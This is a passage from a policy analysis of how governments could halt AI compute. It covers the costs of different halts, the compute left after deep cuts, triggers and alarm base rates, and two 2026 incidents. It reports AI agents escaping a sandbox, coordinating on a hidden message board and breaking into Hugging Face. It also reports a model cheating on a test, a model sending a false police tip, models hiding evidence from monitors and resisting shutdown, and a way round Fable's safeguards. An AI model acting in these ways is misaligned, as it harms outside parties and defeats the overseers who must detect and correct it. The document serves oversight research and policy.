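How disruptive each halt would be depends on what the chips are doing now. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five largest frontier developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a measure that compares each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of an Nvidia H100. OpenAI had the most, at about 1.7 million, and split its compute that year roughly evenly between serving users and R&D, which includes research as well as training.

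Other figures show a slightly larger share going to R&D. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of about 60 to 40. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's 2025 accounts show $10.59 billion of R&D spending going to Microsoft, which supplies much of OpenAI's computing, and $7.5 billion in cost of revenue.

Very little of this spending pays for the training runs people usually mean when they call for a halt. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) separate the final run, which produces a released model, from everything before it, such as experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. They found that the final run took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, also Chinese.

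Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, so the five developers used about 38% of them. If all five split their compute as OpenAI did, their R&D took 19% of the world's AI compute, and their final training runs took about 2%. Most of the rest went to other companies and other kinds of AI. Meta, for instance, was using roughly half its chips in mid-2025 to choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI does not attempt a full breakdown.

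### What each halt would cost

A freeze on frontier training runs would idle about one chip in fifty, and probably not for long. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, so developers could rent out or sell the freed chips. Their computing bills might even fall. Anthropic's bill for the third quarter of 2026 was almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, against revenue of $16.95 billion, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Users would lose less than investors, who have paid for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. People would also wait longer for any benefits of the next models, in medicine for example, and nobody can reliably estimate how large those benefits would be.

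Using the chips freed by a training halt to serve customers means running more copies of existing models. This is harmless if those models are safe, but it gives any misaligned model more compute.

Halting deployed models is far more expensive than halting training. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $105 billion a year, at an annualized rate, by August 2026 (Epoch AI, 2026), so switching off their models would cost them about $2 billion a week in sales. Their customers would lose more than that if they were getting good value, and the shutdown would also affect other companies' models.

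Halting deployed models would affect software firms first. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for the amount of text its models process, and coding is a large part of its business. Hospitals use language models to draft notes and other AI systems to read scans. Banks use AI to catch fraud, and armed forces use it to sort intelligence. Many of these users could go back to older procedures for a few days. After a year that would be much harder, and some would have lost the staff who knew those procedures.

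Halting deployed models is becoming more disruptive. Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and Barnett rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. If a government delays its decision by two years, a halt will be more disruptive and the models will be more capable.

### From a freeze to a full stop

Governments do not have to choose between a training freeze and darkness. There are at least two useful stages in between.

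| Halt | What stops | What keeps running | Hardest thing to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze large training runs | New frontier models | Experiments, research agents, all deployed models | Whether somebody has split up a run or disguised it as inference |
| Bar AI research as well | Experiments, and agents that work on AI | Deployed models doing other work | What a piece of code is for |
| Fall back to older models | The newest models, for everyone | Models with a longer record | Which weights each chip has loaded |
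| Stop everything | All work on industrial AI chips | Consumer hardware and any chips the halt missed | Whether anyone has hidden chips |

The training freeze makes sense if people fear the next model but trust the current ones. It would gain less time than it seems to, because developers would keep about nine-tenths of their R&D compute and could use it to develop better methods.

A ban on research closes that gap but idles roughly half of each developer's compute. It is also hard to apply, because an agent does similar work with similar tools whether it is speeding up a database or a training program. Inspectors could forbid a developer's research staff to use agents and check this through logs and interviews, but they could not do the same for every customer who rents a model over the internet.

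Falling back to an older model works best when the problem is in one model. Suppose a developer's newest model is found to have sabotaged its own safety tests. The developer withdraws it, along with anything trained on its output, and moves customers to the previous year's model. Hospitals and banks lose some quality but keep a working service. Halting particular models has a precedent, since an order in 2026 took two deployed models offline. But a fallback assumes the older model is sound, and nobody may have known to check it for the same fault. Someone must also have kept the older model ready to run. Buterin's lock can't carry out a fallback because it can't distinguish between models.

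A full stop requires the least judgement about models and code. It is the right choice if officials cannot tell which models are affected, or if they suspect that an AI has tampered with the systems they would use to find out. But a full stop is so disruptive that, if it is the only option, officials probably won't use it in response to an early, ambiguous warning for which a freeze or a fallback would have been enough.

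### What a 90% or 99% cut would leave

Buterin's cut is so deep that it sounds like a full stop. In absolute terms, though, a great deal of compute would remain.

Start with the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. To bring that up to date, Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, gives growth in compute capacity of 2.6 times in a year. If running chips grew at that rate, the world will end 2026 with about 42 million. A 90% cut would leave 4.2 million of them and a 99% cut 420,000. (The starting figure could easily be off by a quarter. If new chips take six months to install instead of three, only 12 million were running.)

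A 99% cut would leave 420,000 H100-equivalents, which appears to be enough to train a frontier model. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, is pressing developers to publish how much compute they use to train each model, but for now outsiders have to estimate it. Barnett's upper figure is 100,000 chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so if every chip were that fast, they would amount to 230,000 H100-equivalents, well below what the cut would leave. The remaining compute would also exceed that of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents that Anthropic agreed to rent from xAI.

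Arithmetic operations give a second check. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. If training achieves a third of that, 420,000 of them working for 100 days perform

420,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 3) × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations.

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by common estimates, so the remaining chips could supply enough compute for about 120 such runs in 100 days. Buterin's pause would last one to two years. Even the deeper cut therefore leaves enough compute for a frontier training run, if somebody can bring the remaining chips together. This is partly because training runs have lately grown more slowly than total compute, so developers have more compute available relative to the size of a single run, as Epoch AI observes.

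The remainder could also run many copies. A terabyte of weights fills the memory of 13 H100s, so in practice each copy takes two eight-chip servers. At 16 chips per copy, 420,000 H100s could hold about 26,000 copies. The number of simultaneous agents is a better measure, because each copy can work on several tasks at once. Artificial Analysis, on its *All articles* page, describes a test that replays real coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Nvidia's older H200 served 1.4 agents per chip and its newer GB300 served 57.5, according to Wccftech. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and a GB300 as roughly 2.5.

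| Cut, from 42 million | H100-equivalents left | Agents, if only H200s are left | Agents, if only GB300s are left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.2 million | 5.9 million | 97 million |
| 99% | 420,000 | 590,000 | 9.7 million |

The most capable models need more hardware per agent. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could support. Their figures imply roughly 11 to 57 times fewer agents with a top model than with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient Chinese model. If the test used a model about as demanding as DeepSeek's, 9.7 million agents would fall to between 170,000 and 880,000 with a top model. That would still be a large workforce working around the clock.

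The GB300s left after a 99% cut can support more agents than the H200s left after a 90% cut. The age of the remaining chips matters more here than the difference between Buterin's two percentages. If the lock spreads through new chips, as he intends, the chips left running will be old ones, which helps his plan. If governments instead shut down the oldest data centres first because they are the least useful, they could report a 90% cut in operations while reducing the amount of AI running by much less.

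The calculation would leave out some chips. By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, four million more than were running. An order addressed to working data centres would not cover chips still in warehouses and on lorries, and those four million alone are nearly ten times what a 99% cut would leave. The true total is somewhat higher, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only the largest designers of AI chips.

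### Rules for the chips that remain

The size of the cut therefore matters less than the rules for using the remaining compute. Without a rule to prevent it, the owners with the most chips before the halt will have the most afterwards. Five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and Google alone owned about a quarter. If Google still owned that share of 42 million H100-equivalents and every owner gave up 99%, Google would keep about 105,000, which could do the work of 30 GPT-4 training runs in 100 days. Compute is also concentrated by country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the compute shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, so either government could assemble a large cluster from what was left on its own territory.

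A halt must therefore limit how many of the remaining chips may work on one job, whoever owns them. A thousand H100-equivalents would take about a year to match the training of GPT-4, a model far behind the frontier. If inspectors kept every group of linked chips below that size, nobody could train a frontier model during the pause without joining hundreds of groups.

Barnett wants the chips gathered into a few monitored data centres, but chips in the same building don't have to share a network. Inspectors could have operators cut the fast links between groups of chips and then check the cables, which is simpler than working out what the chips are computing. Training methods that work over slow connections would weaken this rule. For groups too small to monitor, Barnett mentions a cap on total memory. He also suggests that internet providers could watch for the data transfers that training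 between sites produces, although a competent adversary might hide them.

The same authorities would have to decide whom the remaining chips should serve. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 870,000 H100-equivalents to serve about a billion people. The 4.2 million left by a 90% cut could run nearly five services of that size, and the 420,000 left by a 99% cut could run about half of one. A 90% cut could therefore spare hospitals, payment systems and many other users if governments had listed them beforehand. Without a list, the chips would probably go to the highest bidders, including AI developers.

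Limits on pooling chips do little about a dangerous model that already exists. A group of a thousand H200s, small enough to satisfy the rule, could run 1,400 of the test's agents. The same amount of compute in GB300s could run 23,000. To keep such a model off the remaining chips, inspectors would have to check which weights each group had loaded, which would require verification tools that Barnett says are still prototypes.

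## Setting the trigger and noticing it

Whichever kind of halt governments prefer, someone has to notice a reason to order it. A trigger is a sign, agreed on beforehand, that starts either the halt itself or an urgent decision about whether to halt. Ideally, it would appear while a halt could still work and would rarely be a false alarm. Every sign proposed so far falls short of at least one of these criteria.

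### Thresholds in company policies

Large AI developers already have something like triggers in their safety policies. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a company typically tests a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, and plans in advance which safety measures each level of capability will require. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China needed ways to monitor AI, spot its risks early and respond to emergencies. The paper compares the companies' policies with the preventive stages of China's emergency planning, which closely resemble them. This similarity might make it easier to draft one trigger for both countries.

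A model can cross a capability threshold before it has done anything wrong, so this is potentially the earliest warning sign. But a capable model may be well behaved, and a test before release comes late if the company's staff have been using the model for months. The company also writes the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results, and it has obvious reasons to conclude that its model falls just short of the threshold.

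For example, Anthropic's policy has a threshold for the acceleration of AI research. Acceleration matters for a pause because it leaves less time for every later step. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's contribution is a plausible reason for the speed-up.

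METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best outside evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 if other developers' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check why METR chose an estimate of about two.

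Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet made it twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of that report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. If the July models had already crossed the threshold, almost four months passed before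 Anthropic said it had been met.

This was a slow reading of a rather blurred instrument. Even so, the acceleration may be larger than "twice as fast" suggests. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, reasons backwards from the doubling. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and experiments, and in a simple model where the two count equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour:

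2 to 3 times the discoveries needs 2² to 3², or 4 to 9, times the labour.

Easy ideas also run out faster, so Cotra raises the figure to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Cotra's estimate rests on several guesses, one of them squared, so it could easily be far off. But if it is roughly right and the effect compounds, she thinks a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

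Few people outside the company could have anticipated this. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. A government that wants to use acceleration as a trigger therefore needs regular access to developers' internal figures. Commissioning an 11-week study once it gets worried would be too slow. The government would also need to insist on better arguments from developers. METR (2026) had already judged in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report overlooked how much AI could speed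 up research before fully automating it.

### Misbehaviour

Incidents in which a model does something nobody intended are more persuasive than test scores, because something has actually happened. But minor incidents are so common that a pause triggered by every one would keep the world's chips off most of the time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, accidentally gave one model a cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve. AISI reports that the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert, though it did no damage. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds, since its monitor may miss some cases.

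Resistance to shutdown sounds like a better trigger because a pause is itself a kind of shutdown, but it is hard to interpret. Gruetzemacher (2026) lists it with scheming and deception among the behaviours that make loss of control a legitimate near-term concern. However, a model trained to finish its tasks may interfere with an order to stop only because stopping would leave the task undone. That is also dangerous, but a developer might be able to train it out. A model that was trying to stay in operation might obey every order until it could safely disobey one, so obedience in a shutdown test is weak evidence that a model is safe.

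Developers increasingly rely on monitors to see any of this, usually other AI models that read an agent's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces a May 2026 report, based on 25 expert interviews, on how oversight might degrade. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported from AISI's own tests that many of the properties monitors depend on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Weaker monitoring makes a month without warnings less reassuring, though it doesn't mean that a model is dangerous.

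### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence of how quickly people would notice a real case comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to find answers to a cybersecurity test. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

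| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in a training run tries to get round its block on internet access | No recorded alarm |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet | An internal OpenAI team sees some of this at about the same time |
| 26–27 June | Agents take control of an internal server | On-call staff, after an alert; they advise that the run need not stop |
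| 5 July | OpenAI takes the server offline | Responders find that the intruders had administrator-level control |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests, and agents are on the internet again a day later | Nobody for 11 days |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, source unknown | The public |
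| 19–20 July | A fresh alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and the two companies match the stolen credentials | Both companies now know the source |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models did it | Everyone |
| 25 July | OpenAI has stopped all training and inference for the main model involved | |

From 8 May, the public waited 74 days to learn what was happening. OpenAI took 12 days from 8 July, when the agents got out again, to connect its models with the attack. Hugging Face had far less information, but caught the intruders within days of the weekend when they moved through its systems. It could not tell whose AI they were, and reported them to the police.

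On 17 July OpenAI did contact Hugging Face, but as a worried customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, agents set off the alert by doing something else on OpenAI's own network that played no part in the break-in, so the company found the source partly by luck. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* puts the gap between the announcement of the attack and the naming of its source at five days. During that time, a government deciding on a halt would have known that an autonomous AI was attacking companies but not which data centre to switch off.

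The agents' behaviour was conspicuous. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. According to Mowshowitz's summary, *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026), about 700 agents took part and left more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. OpenAI's staff had found the board weeks earlier, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not learned of its significance. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response. Most of the delay came from people seeing signs without understanding them, which better sensors would not have fixed.

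A much smaller case went unnoticed for longer. In July a Claude model, Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip on its own initiative to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and for two months neither Anthropic nor the police knew that an AI had sent it. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Fortune reported that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Nobody seems to have been harmed.

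### Why neither case led to a wider halt

No government or international body had agreed beforehand that events like these should prompt even a discussion of a halt. A worldwide halt would also have been hard to justify, especially in response to the false tip. thezvi notes that the agents had already mostly stopped by the time Hugging Face shut them out. They ran on OpenAI's own chips, so OpenAI could switch them off by itself, and switching off everyone else's chips would have achieved nothing more.

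A series of local halts followed. OpenAI stopped the main model and those derived from it. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations after a separate incident in which agents on one of its tests acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains the security changes AISI made before resuming most of its work around the start of October.

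These responses were proportionate, but they make a poor rehearsal for a global pause. The agents wanted test answers. Had they wanted to copy their model's weights to computers abroad, they would have had from 8 July to 19 July to try before OpenAI's alert. A trigger that waits for proof of serious harm would not have gone off in time, and even one that counted any break-in at an outside company would have had no known source until 20 July. (The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House, would not even require developers to report such events if they happened during structured testing, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.)

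### How often an alarm would be real

If the trigger were very sensitive, most of its alarms would be false, because real emergencies are presumably rare.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in any given month there is a 1% chance that an AI is really starting to escape control. If it is, the monitors raise an alarm 80% of the time. If it isn't, they raise one by mistake 5% of the time. Take 10,000 such months. In 100 of them the danger is real, and the monitors catch it in 80. In the other 9,900 they give 495 false alarms. So the chance that any particular alarm is real is

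80 ÷ (80 + 495) ≈ 14%.

About six in seven alarms are false, even though the monitors are usually right. Small changes in the assumptions change this share a lot.

| Assumption changed | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Monitors catch every real danger | 17% |
| Monitors catch 40% of real dangers | 7% |
| False alarms in 0.5% of safe months | 62% |
| Real danger in 0.1% of months | 1.6% |
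| Two independent monitors both raise an alarm | 72% |

Cutting false alarms by a factor of ten would make it much easier to decide what an alarm means, while perfect detection would barely help. Requiring two alarms could also reduce false alarms, but both monitors would go off in only 64% of real emergencies. Two monitors built by the same company, or watching the same logs, are not independent, so a misconfigured test could set off both, and an AI that had learned to deceive one could probably deceive the other.

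The example also shows why AISI's findings matter. With 80% detection, a month without an alarm leaves about a 0.2% chance that something is badly wrong. If detection fell to 40%, that chance would triple to 0.6%, and the people relying on the alarm would not notice the difference.

### How sure officials would need to be

Officials would be wrong to dismiss a 14% chance of disaster. Whether they should halt depends on what they stand to lose each way. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *e* the chance that a halt would prevent the catastrophe if it is, *L* the loss from the catastrophe and *H* the cost of the halt. Halting is worth it on average if

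*p* > *H* ÷ (*e* × *L*).

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion (roughly a year of the world's output), that a halt would prevent it half the time, and that stopping AI chips for a year would cost $5 trillion. Then *p* has to exceed 5 ÷ 50, or 10%, so the 14% alarm narrowly justifies a full stop. A freeze on large training runs might cost $0.2 trillion, and if it worked equally well, *p* would only have to exceed 0.4%. But a freeze would work less well against a model that already exists, so officials would need to know what kind of danger they faced as well as how likely it was.

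If the catastrophe is human extinction, *L* in this formula becomes enormous. At a hundred times the original figure, the risk threshold drops to 0.1%, below the 1% risk that the example assumes in every ordinary month, so governments following the rule would stop before any alarm. People who expect extinction from misaligned AI are therefore consistent when they say they don't want to wait for a trigger.

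The other surprise is that a late alarm has to meet a higher bar. If copies of the AI have already spread and *e* has fallen to 5%, the bar rises to 100%, so even certainty would barely justify a halt. Officials will tend to demand strong evidence before ordering one, but if that evidence takes months to gather, the delay makes the halt less likely to work and raises the bar further.

A false alarm that stopped the world's AI for a year would also make it hard for governments to order another halt, and this arithmetic leaves that harm out.

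### Automatic or discretionary

An automatic trigger starts the halt as soon as an alarm goes off, and people then meet to decide whether to end it, whereas a discretionary trigger requires them to meet before the halt can start. Making the trigger automatic removes the slowest part of the response, which in the opening example was the 40 days that governments took to agree. The remaining 11 days, spent noticing the trigger and carrying out the halt, would fit easily into the 30 available.

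But at the alarm rates above, an automatic trigger would go off about once every 17 months. If each alarm brought a one-year pause, the world's AI chips would be switched off about 40% of the time, mostly because of false alarms. No government would accept that. A six-week halt after each alarm would cover the 40 days of argument and keep the chips off about 7% of the time. That is still a lot, but better monitors would reduce it quickly, and governments could start with something milder than a full stop, such as withdrawing the newest models.

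So the sensible arrangement is probably a short automatic halt that ends unless officials extend it. Buterin's lock could do this, since the signing bodies would only have to withhold their weekly signatures for a while. They could also agree to sign only if each large developer had filed a satisfactory safety report that week. A missing report would then stop the chips, so a company could not delay a halt by keeping quiet.

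Automatic triggers invite manipulation, however. A developer whose findings could switch off its own data centres has a strong reason not to look hard. Lawyers could argue for months over a trigger like Anthropic's threshold, which is set at 2, because the estimate is 1.97 and depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. A hostile state might fake an alarm to disrupt its rivals. An AI that understood the rule could stay just below the threshold, or set off the trigger so often that governments raised the threshold. Signs that are easy to verify, such as a model's weights turning up where they should not be, are harder to dispute than a rate of progress, but they tend to come late.

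### Preparing the people who see the alarm

Someone still has to decide whether an event counts as an alarm. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to make that decision about an odd pattern of activity, with no reason to expect that it would be in the news a month later.

There is fairly little research on preparing such people for a real emergency. Gruetzemacher complains that very little work addresses what to do once an AI is operating outside human control, compared with the work on preventing it. RAND, an American policy research organisation, published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which recommends, among other things, that governments and developers foster strong safety cultures and build security into systems from the start. The July incident shows that safety culture determines whether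 a tired engineer stops a valuable test over something that will probably turn out to be nothing, and whether managers thank the engineer if the alarm proves false.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to an AI crisis. Similar exercises could test a trigger cheaply. Organisers could give participants the real sequence of alerts from May to July 2026, without saying how it ended, and record the day they first wanted to stop something.

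Responders would also benefit from a common scale of severity. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes degrees of loss of control, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses five levels. At the highest level, corrective measures no longer work and few options for containment remain. The trigger for a pause has to sit well below that level, because officials who wait until they are sure an incident has reached it will act too late.

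Investigators will also need working tools. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. The safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran an open-weight Chinese model on its own machines. A full stop would switch off such tools while investigators were trying to find out whether the alarm was real. Any halt should exempt a small, isolated cluster for them, running a model that they have good reason to trust.

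### Danger without warning

The most serious objection to any trigger is that there may be no warning sign in time. An AI capable of escaping might also realise that misbehaviour would get it shut down, and so behave well until its copies were out of reach. The first visible sign would then come too late for a pause to work.

The Institute for Security and Technology thinks loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social, economic and political decisions. Gradual change would leave time to respond, although people may also get used to it and never see a moment that seems to call for a pause. The Hugging Face incident supports the view that there would be time, because agents misbehaved visibly for two months before they did serious damage.

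Copies of a single model share the same weights and tend to reason alike, so whatever keeps one of them quiet may keep all of them quiet. This makes a large group harder to detect than it would be if its members acted independently. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1% chance of exposing the group, the chance that at least one would do so is 99.9%. The July agents also made little effort to hide from people who knew what to look for, so they may be a poor guide to how visible a careful AI would be. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has already fallen behind what AI can do.

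It would be better to rely less on catching an AI misbehaving. Faster research is hard to measure, but it shows up in the models a company builds, whether or not any of them misbehaves. A model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, but a developer would probably notice if its own research had doubled in speed. Triggers based on capability will go off while the models still seem friendly, and people will find them annoying for that reason.

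Making misbehaviour harder to hide would also help. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that developers should treat the tools that record what agents do as critical to security. Developers could, for example, send logs to a separate system that no agent can alter and have people outside the company read a sample of them. These measures would not catch an AI that behaved well until it escaped. To stop such an AI, a halt would have to begin because of what the model could do, before anyone had caught it misbehaving.

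## Deciding to halt: who has authority and how long it takes

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. It did so because of what the models could do, although neither had misbehaved. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was for a small group of partners who used it to defend software against attack. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, no government had suspended general access to a model before.

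### The order of 12 June

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, started it more or less by accident. Its researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, and had told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the flaw on a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, whom he spoke to the same day.

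Most of the times below come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 (Eastern Time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| Thursday 11 June | Jassy tells officials about the way round the safeguards |
| Friday 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down |
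| 5:21 pm | A letter from the Commerce Department reaches Anthropic |
| About 10 pm | Both models are offline for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, relaying Politico, describes about 24 hours in which senior officials tried to persuade the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Digital Today, drawing on the same reporting, adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to the phone after an hour and a quarter and then had three calls with about six officials. But a source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no sign before the ultimatum that it saw a threat to national security. Persuasion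 failed in either case, and both models were still running when the 90 minutes ran out at half past two. They stopped only after a letter with legal force arrived.

The letter barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the models without a licence, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign staff. It did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

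The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department sends such letters fairly regularly about chip sales to China, but that this one was unprecedented in breadth. The department cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a regulation meant to keep goods away from foreign military intelligence.

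The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two new steps by the department. It treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas an earlier rule had covered only weights. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 took the opposite view of cloud software. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". By the end of June, a customer with employees in Canada had sued.

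None of this slowed the halt, because Anthropic complied before arguing. A company that expected to win could have asked a judge to suspend the order that evening.

Anthropic argued that the technique was narrow and exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other companies' models could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed well out of line with the report. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that, in two weeks of tests, every model the company tried could reproduce the report's one working attack, even its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has a stake in this result, but it named the models so other people can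 repeat the test, whereas the government's letter had not described the danger.

So this very quick halt was probably a response to a minor problem, and undoing it took 18 days. In that time Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests than before.

### Why it was so quick

The government decided about a day after Jassy's call, and Anthropic took less than five hours to comply. Governments in the opening example needed 40 days to agree, so the June decision was roughly 40 times faster.

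It was fast because one cabinet secretary could sign the letter under existing laws, and because one company could do everything the letter required and wanted to obey the law. If the Commerce Department had needed the agreement of China, or even of Congress, negotiations would only have begun on 12 June.

No model had escaped, either. The order cut off customers but left the weights in place. As Anthropic describes the controls, American staff could have kept running both models inside the company, so a misbehaving AI could have kept operating there too. Export law is poorly suited to stopping Americans from running an unreleased model on American chips, which is probably how a dangerous model would first appear.

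### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in Congress would give the government a power specifically for halting AI. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines a system as "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The bill covers a company if it operates such a system, offers it to others, and together with its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

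The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users and shut the system down. Its emergency power would depend on a "covered incident", of which there are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
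- It conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitor or a shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by subverting a monitor or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario.

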